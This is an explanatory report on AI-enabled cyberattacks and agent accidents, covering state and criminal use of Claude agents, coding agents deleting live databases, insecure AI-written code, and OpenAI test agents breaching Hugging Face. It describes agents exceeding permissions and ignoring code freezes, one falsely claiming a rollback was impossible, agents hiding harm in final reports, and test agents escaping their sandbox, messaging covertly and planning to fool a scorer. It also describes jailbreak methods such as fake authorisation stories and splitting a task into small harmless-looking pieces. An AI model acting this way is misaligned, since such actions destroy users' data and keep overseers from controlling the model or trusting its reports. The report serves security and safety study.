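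Anthropic was more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk. Secrecy about the new findings denies attackers a starting point, but it also stops other cryptographers from checking the work and leaves organisations unsure which of their systems to replace first.

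Secrecy protects people only until someone else finds the same weaknesses. The statement warns that American companies are not the only ones doing such research. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own switch to post-quantum cryptography forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. In the model, an attacker who finds a known flaw at a rate of 0.001 per day has a 67% chance of finding it within three years but only an 18% chance within 200 days. Organisations that take the full three years don't benefit from the two companies' earlier switch. If the weaknesses allow decryption, people whose encrypted messages an attacker has already copied don't benefit either, because a new algorithm protects only what people send after the switch.

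## Threat reports on criminals and states that use agents

Criminals and government spies have used AI agents to break into real organisations since at least mid-2025. In the best-documented cases, agents did most of the technical work, while people chose the victims and decided what to do with the stolen data. The agents mostly used old methods, but carried them out faster and against more victims. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI models or security services, and outsiders can check only part of it.

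### How misuse comes to light

A provider can see what its customers ask a model to do and what the model does in response. At Anthropic, automated safeguards flag suspicious accounts, and investigators study and ban them and share what they learn with the authorities. The investigators often see an attack in more detail than the victim does, but only while the attacker is using Claude. Some details also come only from the attackers' claims. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that intruders at an energy company claimed they could control the car chargers in customers' homes, but not whether this was true.

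Security firms examine the traces an intruder left on the victim's systems, so they can study an attack whichever model the intruder used. But they rarely see the prompts and usually have to infer what the AI did. Google has both kinds of evidence because it runs the Gemini models and owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models. Skilled attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid being watched, so the firm thinks Anthropic's data understate what the most capable attackers do. The published cases also make ordinary misuse look more dramatic than it is, because Anthropic selects the most notable and novel ones, which it says "aren't typical misuse".

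### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code in a data-theft campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal wrote the agent a file of standing instructions, which set out preferred methods and a cover story that the work was authorised security testing. The agent searched for vulnerable systems, helped break into networks, collected credentials and copied personal, medical and financial records.

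The agent also read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand and wrote a ransom note for each victim. The demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin but were occasionally higher. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files and did not use the usual ransomware tactic of encrypting them. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid.

Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

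People chose the targets and approved the move from exploring a system to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. Between these approvals, groups of Claude Code agents explored the networks, found and exploited weaknesses, and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. In one typical sequence, the agents worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

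The operators got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of security firms and splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate alone. A request to test the web shop's order page could likewise be legitimate work or part of an attack.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity. Like the company's counts of tool calls, this figure is hard to interpret. An agent that checks a thousand addresses adds more activity than a person who decides which ministry to attack, though the attack may depend more on the person's decision.

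Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It often overstated its findings, claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Investigators have to check too. They can't count victims just by reading an agent's reports, because a break-in it recorded as successful may have failed.

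### Espionage and extortion in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. Its most detailed espionage case is about GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

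People made each targeting decision and refined the agents' instructions. The agents set up the servers for deceptive emails, ran commands on victims' systems and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. In one operation, the group accessed live camera streams because authorisation checks were missing, the same general kind of flaw as in the web shop's order page.

GTG-20006 also had agents monitor whether security products could detect its malware. When a product detected it, the agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer did. New detection rules used to slow attackers down because someone had to rebuild their tools. If agents can do this in hours, such rules will delay attackers much less, though Anthropic says only that capable attackers could "at least in theory" outpace defenders this way.

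The main criminal case involves GTG-50014, a cluster of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to leak it. The affiliates often gave agents a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen credential gave access to, and let the agents work out the details. In many cases the operators may not have understood the systems they were stealing from. After breaking into one software supplier, an affiliate took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

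Two smaller operations illustrate who else can now run such campaigns. In the first, a lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist then used the stolen data and records from earlier leaks to build a search engine for looking up a political movement's supporters by name. The second was run by a Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates. Its AI agents searched the software of network devices for flaws around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some of these may not be real, as with the candidates from Anthropic's own search.

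All these attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards. The 2026 cases therefore provide little evidence of what criminals could do with the models that performed best on AISI's ranges.

### What 832 banned accounts did

Individual cases can't show what most attackers use AI for. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked at 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account did and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques.

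Most accounts used AI to prepare attacks. The most common product was malware, which 560 accounts (67.3%) used AI to write. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used AI to move between machines inside a network, which was a large part of the agents' work in the espionage campaigns. GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 were therefore unusual even among the attackers Anthropic caught.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up the threat the person posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They say better detection may explain part of this rise, but they also saw more people with low or moderate skill using AI in live operations.

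The selection of accounts makes the trend harder to interpret. The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned, chosen because investigators knew enough about them to classify the techniques used. If investigators got better at documenting intrusions during the year, the later accounts would look more dangerous even if attackers had not changed. The sample also can't show whether the number of attackers is growing.

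Accounts that used AI to move within networks scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of this gap may arise because the score counts impact, and someone already inside a victim's network can do more damage than someone still writing malware.

Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. This may be because AI makes up for a lack of skill. It could also be because the most skilled attackers avoid Claude or don't get caught, which would leave too narrow a range of skill in the sample to show a strong correlation.

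Google reports more mundane uses than Anthropic does. Attackers mostly use language models as other people do, it says, for research and troubleshooting. The difference may come partly from the samples, since 80% of the accounts in Anthropic's study misused Claude Code, a tool for writing and running software.

### The first AI-developed zero-day

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The exploit required a valid username and password, but it bypassed the second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers. Criminals had planned to use it against many victims at once. Google alerted the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

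Google did not see the criminals' prompts and doesn't think they used Gemini. It inferred AI's role from the exploit, a script with tutorial-like explanations, a textbook layout and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google has "high confidence" that AI helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The type of flaw is some evidence that AI helped find it. The tool's developer had built a mistaken assumption about whom to trust into the code, an error that conventional scanners tend to miss and language models are good at spotting.

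Google saw APT45, a North Korean state group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. A group with suspected links to China used agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform.

Google's descriptions of attackers' use of AI changed considerably within a year. In November 2025, it reported the first malware that calls a language model while it runs, and called this development "still nascent". In February 2026, it said that attackers were "beginning to show interest" in building agents. By September, according to CyberInsider, it was describing a criminal who had used several agents to build and launch a large credential-theft campaign in under six hours. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said it was now safe to assume that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", as quoted in ITPro's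 *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. His statement is a working assumption for defenders rather than a count, and it includes attackers who only ask a chatbot to translate an email.

### Speed, scale and depth

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with the other means available. Anthropic judges it by speed, scale and depth. GTG-50014 showed speed in one intrusion, when it went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The activist's 42 targets are an example of scale. GTG-20006 showed depth when it stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart, which revealed the drone's components, its suppliers and an unannounced product.

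These examples show what attackers achieved with AI, but uplift also depends on what they would have achieved without it. In Anthropic's expert judgement, such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. That is probably right for the lone activist, but ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts. A fair test of uplift for GTG-50014 would compare its thefts with the same people's thefts before they had agents, counting the hours and people each took.

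The three measures can also lead to different conclusions. In an example with invented numbers, a criminal has one week and can choose between ordinary hacking tools, an open-weight model and the best commercial model.

| Means | Targets tried | Success rate | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Open-weight model | 150 | 4% | 6 |
| Best commercial model | 200 | 4% | 8 |

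With the commercial model, the criminal tries ten times as many targets as with ordinary tools but gets only four times as many victims, because the agent succeeds against a smaller share of them. AI adds six victims in this example, since the criminal gets eight with the commercial model and two with ordinary tools. A provider that bans this customer would prevent only two of the eight, because the criminal can switch to the open-weight model and still get six. Open-weight models trail the leading models by 4 to 7 months, which limits how long a provider's own contribution to uplift lasts.

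A controlled trial would give the clearest evidence of how much agents help beginners. Researchers would randomly give people without security training either an agent or only a search engine and ordinary tools, then count the steps each group completed on the same practice network. METR's pilot also used random assignment, but it compared two models, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, on a programming task.

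AISI's ranges provide indirect evidence of how much AI helps beginners. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of them, The Last Ones, without help in most of its attempts. A beginner who could run that model without safeguards should do about as well, while one without AI would presumably get almost nowhere. The uplift for beginners on this range must therefore be large.

An agent can do the technical work of a crime for a beginner who still doesn't know how to avoid arrest or get paid. One operator in GTG-50014 ran a sophisticated system for collecting credentials but left the address of one of their own servers and several access tokens exposed.

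Anthropic's August 2025 report also covers North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false identities. They appeared unable to do basic technical tasks or communicate professionally without AI. If so, AI gave them skills they lacked. But Anthropic judged them by what they asked Claude, and people who hand every task to an assistant may look less capable than they are.

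If AI makes many attackers much more capable, the effect should eventually appear in overall statistics. *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) reports that attackers exploited more than 20 zero-days in August 2026, compared with about eight a month a year earlier. Mishcon de Reya cites Verizon's annual report on data breaches, in which vulnerability exploitation rose from 20% to 31% of breaches and overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in. Both increases are consistent with attackers using AI more, but neither shows how many of them used it. August may also have been an unusual month.

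### Doubts about the reports

Some security specialists criticised Anthropic's November 2025 report because they had no way to check it. Firms that investigate break-ins usually publish technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so that other organisations can look for the same intruder. Anthropic published none for GTG-1002. Outsiders had to take its word for the number of victims, the link to China and the 80–90% estimate.

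Anthropic has partly answered this criticism. Its September 2026 report includes such traces for several groups, which other organisations can now search for in their own records. Microsoft had also published a report in July on how GTG-20006 used hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices. Anthropic cites that report for the method of attack, so it is stronger evidence that the attacks happened than of what the agents did, for which only Anthropic has the logs.

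Commercial interest is another reason to read these reports with caution. A report of a powerful AI attacker also advertises the model, and Anthropic ended its account of GTG-1002 by urging security teams to try AI for defence. But Anthropic also admitted that spies had used its product for work the product is supposed to refuse, which could put off cautious customers. Google's findings are useful because they are independent of Anthropic's data and draw on victims' systems and on attacks that did not involve Gemini. However, Google also sells AI and security services.

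The most substantial objection is that attackers don't need anything new, because stolen passwords, unpatched devices and deceptive emails worked well before AI. Anthropic agrees that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique, but argues that agents have reduced the effort each attack takes. An attacker who had to spend a week on each victim would ignore a small charity, but might attack it if an agent could try a thousand organisations overnight. On this view, the familiar defences still work, but organisations once too small to be worth attacking now need them as well.

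This argument is plausible, and the speed of the GTG-50014 thefts supports it. Testing it properly would require data on the victims. If lower costs matter as much as Anthropic believes, small organisations should make up a growing share of victims. The cases in Anthropic's report aren't enough to test this, because the company is more likely to select an unusual theft from an airline than a routine one from a charity.

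### Has an attack been autonomous from end to end?

In November 2025, Anthropic considered Claude's false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A year later, Google announced that Russian-speaking hackers had used a system called exploit_agent to run the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

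Whether it was the first depends on how much human involvement the definition allows. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described agents that explored, broke into and stole from several victims at once for hours or days with minimal human input. It said that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as which targets to attack and how to make money from the results.

Earlier statements that no attack had been fully autonomous are now out of date if "end to end" means everything between receiving a target and stealing its data. The September cases don't meet a broader definition that also includes choosing the victim and collecting the money. Kidwai explains that the attack tools in Google's November report also need a person to supply a target and an objective. The narrower definition is more useful to a company's security team, which has to defend against the same steps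 no matter who chose the target. The remaining human steps matter more to the police, because a person who negotiates a ransom or moves money can be traced.

Agents' false claims have become less of an obstacle partly because attackers now check them automatically. One group in the September report had its system retest whether each finding gave access before adding it to a report. Such checks are easy to automate because a program can test whether a stolen password works. Agents are so useful in programming for the same reason, since a program can also test the code they write.

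Avoiding detection is harder to check, because an intruder may not find out that an alarm has gone off. Otto reports that Google found automated attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. This matches Irregular's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra was much weaker at evasion than at network attacks. Even an easily detected attack can succeed if the organisation isn't monitoring its systems.

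More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm from each attack. People directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic reported. Autonomy mainly makes attacks easier to repeat, and attackers no longer have to build the necessary software themselves. The developer of ARTEX, a free tool that coordinates several agents in an attack, withdrew it on 8 October 2026, but the FBI has warned that modified copies and a paid edition are still in use (YAC News, *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says*, 2026). One of the copies contained a backdoor, so some of its users may have been hacked.

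## Damage done during ordinary software work

Agents have deleted live databases and taken a service offline during routine jobs, with no attacker involved. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected public reports of harm by agents since January 2025, leaving out cases where the agent's owner was malicious. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker, and the most common harm was lost data. These numbers don't show how often agents fail, because few people publicly report sessions in which nothing went wrong. Delayed harm is even harder to count, since code that works but contains a vulnerability may cause no trouble for years.

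### Three deleted databases and an outage

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which had credentials for the live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent many times to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the database anyway. The loss was 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies, according to an incident record cited in *SNARE* (2026).

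The agent then told Lemkin that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier version, but the rollback worked, according to Lemkin's posts as quoted by LatestLY. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the loss would have been permanent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not dispute the deletion and called it unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving rollback and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

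The second case involved Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure and uses a "state file" to record what it manages. Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026) describes using Claude Code to help move a website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. To save $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev put the site into the same Terraform setup as DataTalks.Club's course platform, although Claude advised against it.

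Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build duplicates. Grigorev stopped it, asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, and gave it an archive from the old computer for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one, and proposed having Terraform delete everything listed in the state file. That sounded reasonable to Grigorev, so he let it go ahead. But the old state file described the live platform, and the command destroyed its servers, a database with two and a half years of students' work, and the automated backups.

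AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion. Faster support added about 10% to the cloud bill. Grigorev accepts the blame for delegating these commands and for relying on backups he hadn't fully tested.

On 24 April 2026, the agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. PocketOS's founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane, 2026). The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used a token it found in an unrelated file to delete the volume in nine seconds. Crane had created the token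 for managing web domains. The deletion also erased the backups stored on the same volume. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. PocketOS used a three-month-old backup and reconstructed bookings from payment records and emails.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that Railway could not say whether the data was recoverable. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed and that the company had recovered all the data, having kept separate backups elsewhere. Abdelwahab conceded that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. Railway says its project tokens limit access by project and environment, not by type of action, so Crane's complaint about tokens is partly correct.

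The agent's written "confession", which drew much of the attention, is poor evidence of why the agent acted. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. They therefore don't count agents' explanations as evidence of causes.

The fourth case is the most disputed. In December 2025 AWS's Cost Explorer, which tracks customers' spending, was down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to it. The outage affected only that service, in one of 39 regions. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (Hart, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Changes by Kiro normally need approval from two people, but the agent had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected. Amazon called this user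 error, "not AI", and said the same misconfiguration could cause trouble with any tool. According to The Decoder, an AWS employee told the Financial Times that there had been at least two outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable", while Amazon says there was one.

Both explanations can be right. Kiro's permissions allowed it to delete the environment, but they don't explain why it chose to. An ordinary script with the same permissions would have deleted the environment only if somebody had written that step.

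### Why these accidents happen

Replit's agent could reach live data during development work, and tests suggest that such access greatly increases the risk of this kind of accident. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents offline and paired each with a control that lacked only the suspected hazard. In the Replit rebuild, the project's tests used the live database, while in the control they used a temporary one. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Across 108 rebuilds, five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it.

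Finished products such as Codex and Claude Code may do better. Both asked for permission in the re-creation of the Replit incident and deleted nothing, though each had only three runs. The re-creations of the Kiro and Terraform deletions as cloud operations never reproduced the harm, perhaps because the public accounts include little about what happened earlier in those sessions.

A separate test environment doesn't help if the agent can still reach live credentials, as the PocketOS case shows. The stray token and Kiro's inherited permissions both gave an agent far more power than its task required.

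Agents also misread what they are working on. In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to rebuild a test copy of some files. The copy contained 614 Windows folders that were really links to the originals. The agent followed the links while cleaning up and deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes, along with the stored history needed to restore them, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The report is based on the developer's own Reddit post, which is no longer online.

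People often approve actions without being able to judge them. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was at least partly irreversible. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team that had switched off approvals for speed while its agents could access live credentials. Two of the agents deleted tables from live systems. The tables were temporary and nobody lost anything, but no check would have stopped the agents from deleting important ones.

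The evidence on how much instructions help is less clear. Lemkin and Crane both had rules against what their agents did. When Wang and colleagues repeated an existing rule in the user's message, harm stayed at 67% to 80% in the rebuilds where each model did worst. But Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found that Claude Code went beyond its task 17.1% of the time in their paired scenarios without a statement of what it was authorised to do, and never when it had one.

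These results make sense together if instructions work mainly when the agent can tell that they apply. An agent told to leave other folders alone can recognise another folder, but a rule to protect live data won't help if the agent thinks the data is a test copy. Wang and colleagues also tried following each tool output with a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, for instance that the tests delete the live database. This worked better than repeating the rules. It cut harm to 1 in 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the other models still caused harm in up to 62% of sessions. Somebody also has to notice the hazard before they can write such a warning.

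### How small error rates add up

If each action has the same chance p of a harmful error and errors are independent, the chance of at least one harmful error in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of harmful error per action | 40 actions | 200 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 2% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 18% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% | 87% | over 99.9% |

A typical Claude Code session is about forty actions long, so an error rate that hardly matters in one session becomes serious in a job of a thousand actions.

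Errors cluster in particular situations. Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in the harm rates Wang and colleagues reported, while differences between models explained 2%. All five models did harm in 18 of the rebuilt incidents, and none did in 51.

When harmful errors cluster, they affect fewer projects but hit each one repeatedly. Suppose agents take 100 actions in each of 1,000 projects and make a harmful error once in 1,000 actions, which gives about 100 errors. If the errors are independent, about 95 projects have at least one. If they all occur in ten projects with a hidden hazard, where the agent errs on one action in ten, each of those projects has about ten errors. The owner of one of the ten would gain more from removing the hazard than from switching to a slightly better model. A clean record is also less reassuring than it seems. The developer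 who lost 48,218 files had completed ten similar tasks without trouble before the one that involved the linked folders.

The formula can also overestimate or underestimate the risk within a single task. Agents catch many of their mistakes by running tests, which lowers the risk, but one mistake can lead to another. Grigorev's missing state file led to duplicates, then a clean-up, and then the deletion.

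Errors also vary in how much harm they do. Suppose one action in 100 causes an error that takes five minutes to fix, and one in 100,000 deletes something that takes 2,000 hours to rebuild. Over 1,000 actions, the expected repair time is about 50 minutes for the small errors and 20 hours for deletions. An average error rate is a poor measure of this risk because nearly all the errors it counts are small.

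### Vulnerabilities in AI-written code

A coding agent can also do harm by writing code that passes its tests but is insecure. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared the security of human and AI versions of nearly 800,000 functions (small units of a program) in Python, Java and C. They gave models the written description of each human function, then ran automated scanners on both versions. The AI versions had more security problems, and more severe ones, in Python and Java. In C, where programmers manage memory by hand, the human versions had more of the severe problems.

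This comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models. They saw only a description, while many of the human functions came from mature projects whose maintainers had years to improve them. Most of the models were also old. The researchers later tested the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 functions, and scanners found security problems in about a third of its answers. But the functions came from a set chosen for being especially prone to problems, so a third is not the normal rate.

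Studies of published code give lower figures. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, scanned GitHub files that developers had labelled as AI-generated and found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9% of them. Vulnerabilities were most common in Python files, affecting 16% to 18.5% depending on the AI tool. Scanners miss flaws such as the web shop's missing check, so the true rates are probably higher. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that people had introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities it traced. This doesn't show that AI code is safer, since people may also have written most of the code.

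*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. In each task, the agent writes the code where the vulnerability used to be, from a description that never mentions security. Hidden tests then check whether the code works and whether a known attack succeeds against it. Six leading agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%.

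Wu and colleagues chose places where the original code had been vulnerable, so the original programmers had failed every time. The result therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of all AI-written code is insecure. It does show that agents often repeat people's mistakes when nobody mentions security, and that passing tests of whether code works is little evidence that it is safe.

The evidence on whether newer models write more secure code is mixed. An early study found vulnerabilities in about 40% of programs written by GitHub Copilot, according to *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025). *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a later study in which 45% of samples failed security tests and newer models did no better. The two percentages can't be read as a trend because the studies used different tasks. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun,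 Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites other work in which newer generations produced fewer vulnerabilities, though still a significant number.

General advice to write secure code helps only a little. In *Broken by Default* (2026), such advice reduced the average vulnerability rate of five older models from 64.8% to 60.8% on 50 prompts. Automatically refining the standing instructions worked better in *SecureForge* (2026), making code from leading models more secure and more likely to pass its tests.

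Sun and colleagues found that agents also write less secure code when similar code elsewhere in the project is insecure. They gave agents identical tasks in real C and C++ projects and varied only the security of that similar code. When it was insecure, the share of secure answers was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. An agent that adds an invoice page to the web shop might therefore copy the order page's missing check. The effect was much smaller when agents wrote new web applications next to unrelated ones. Security hints reduced the copying of insecure code but didn't stop it. The agents tested included recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

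### Can agents clean up after themselves?

Agents can also review and repair code well, as their work on Firefox and the British government's code shows. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to check their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. The agents therefore often knew enough to avoid the flaw but didn't use that knowledge while writing the code, which is a good argument for a separate review.

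If such a review caught 70% of new vulnerabilities and the agent repaired them all, 30% would remain. A company would still end up with more new vulnerabilities than before if its agents wrote more than about 3.3 times as much code at the same initial rate of flaws. This calculation favors the review, because Sun and colleagues asked about code they already knew to be vulnerable, while a real reviewer also has to deal with false alarms in sound code.

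Agents can also repair old flaws in human-written code. These repairs may make the code that agents write later more secure too, because secure existing code had that effect on their new code. Whether AI makes a company's software safer overall probably depends on how much of the time saved on writing code the company uses for review and repair.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct way to prevent accidents is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. A token limited to PocketOS's staging environment could not have deleted the live database. But somebody has to create and renew these narrow credentials, and the agent has to stop whenever it lacks one, so people are tempted to give it a single broad token instead.

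Separate accounts for testing and live systems also limit the damage, provided the agent has no credentials for the live account. They cost money and take work to maintain, and a test copy with invented data may not reproduce bugs that only real data triggers.

Backups should be stored where the agent's credentials give it no access, and the owner should practise restoring them. Grigorev's system now restores the latest backup to a new database every night, checks that it works and shuts it down to save money. This requires extra storage and maintenance, and an accident could still destroy up to a day's work. Delayed deletion avoids that loss if someone notices the mistake in time. Abdelwahab says Railway's API now allows 48 hours to undo a deletion, as its dashboard already did. However, data that people meant to delete then takes up space for two more days.

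Human approval is the most time-consuming remedy. Grigorev now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands personally, which loses much of the convenience of an agent. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a simulated user who approved only what the task required prevented all harm, but GPT-5.6-luna then finished only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without a defence. Real users would also be less attentive. Asking for approval only when an action is hard to undo makes more sense, but a filter that looks for dangerous commands by name will miss some, because there are many ways to delete a file.

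Zhong and colleagues instead built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual with fewer interruptions. The user still has to review the changes, and the system can't take back a request to an outside service such as Railway. It can, however, ask the user before an agent opens a sensitive file, which might have kept the PocketOS agent from reading the token.

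## Investigations of agents that attacked real systems during tests

The agents that deleted Lemkin's, Grigorev's and Crane's databases were doing ordinary programming work. In 2026, several AI companies and Britain's AISI found that agents had also attacked real organisations during tests of hacking skill. The testers had ordered an attack each time, but only on practice targets. Because they kept detailed records of the agents' commands and written reasoning, they could investigate in more depth than most companies can after losing a database.

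### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which agents build exploits from known flaws. Most of the agents that later caused trouble used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were instructed to use only the flaw specified in the task, and were supposed to have no internet access or contact with one another. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking in its products to measure what the models could do without them.

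Some agents, mostly ones with tasks they could not solve, got past the network restrictions and also began leaving messages for each other on an internal service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board in about five days. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.) About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

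The agents gained nothing by this. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task, but they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they obtained the text. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have submitted their answers and passed.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the attack, but Wijk and colleagues think most agents wanted information about the scorer so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 seemed to have this as their main motive, and about 30 seemed to want solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model classified the motives and the researchers had no time to check its work closely, so the exact split is uncertain.

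Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it saw this as manipulation. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group, which is hard to explain if each agent only wanted a good score. OpenAI believes the habit of cooperating carried over from training in which agents legitimately share a task.

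OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff traced it to the message board but let the test continue. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the security team closed the routes it knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not realise that the agents had been communicating.

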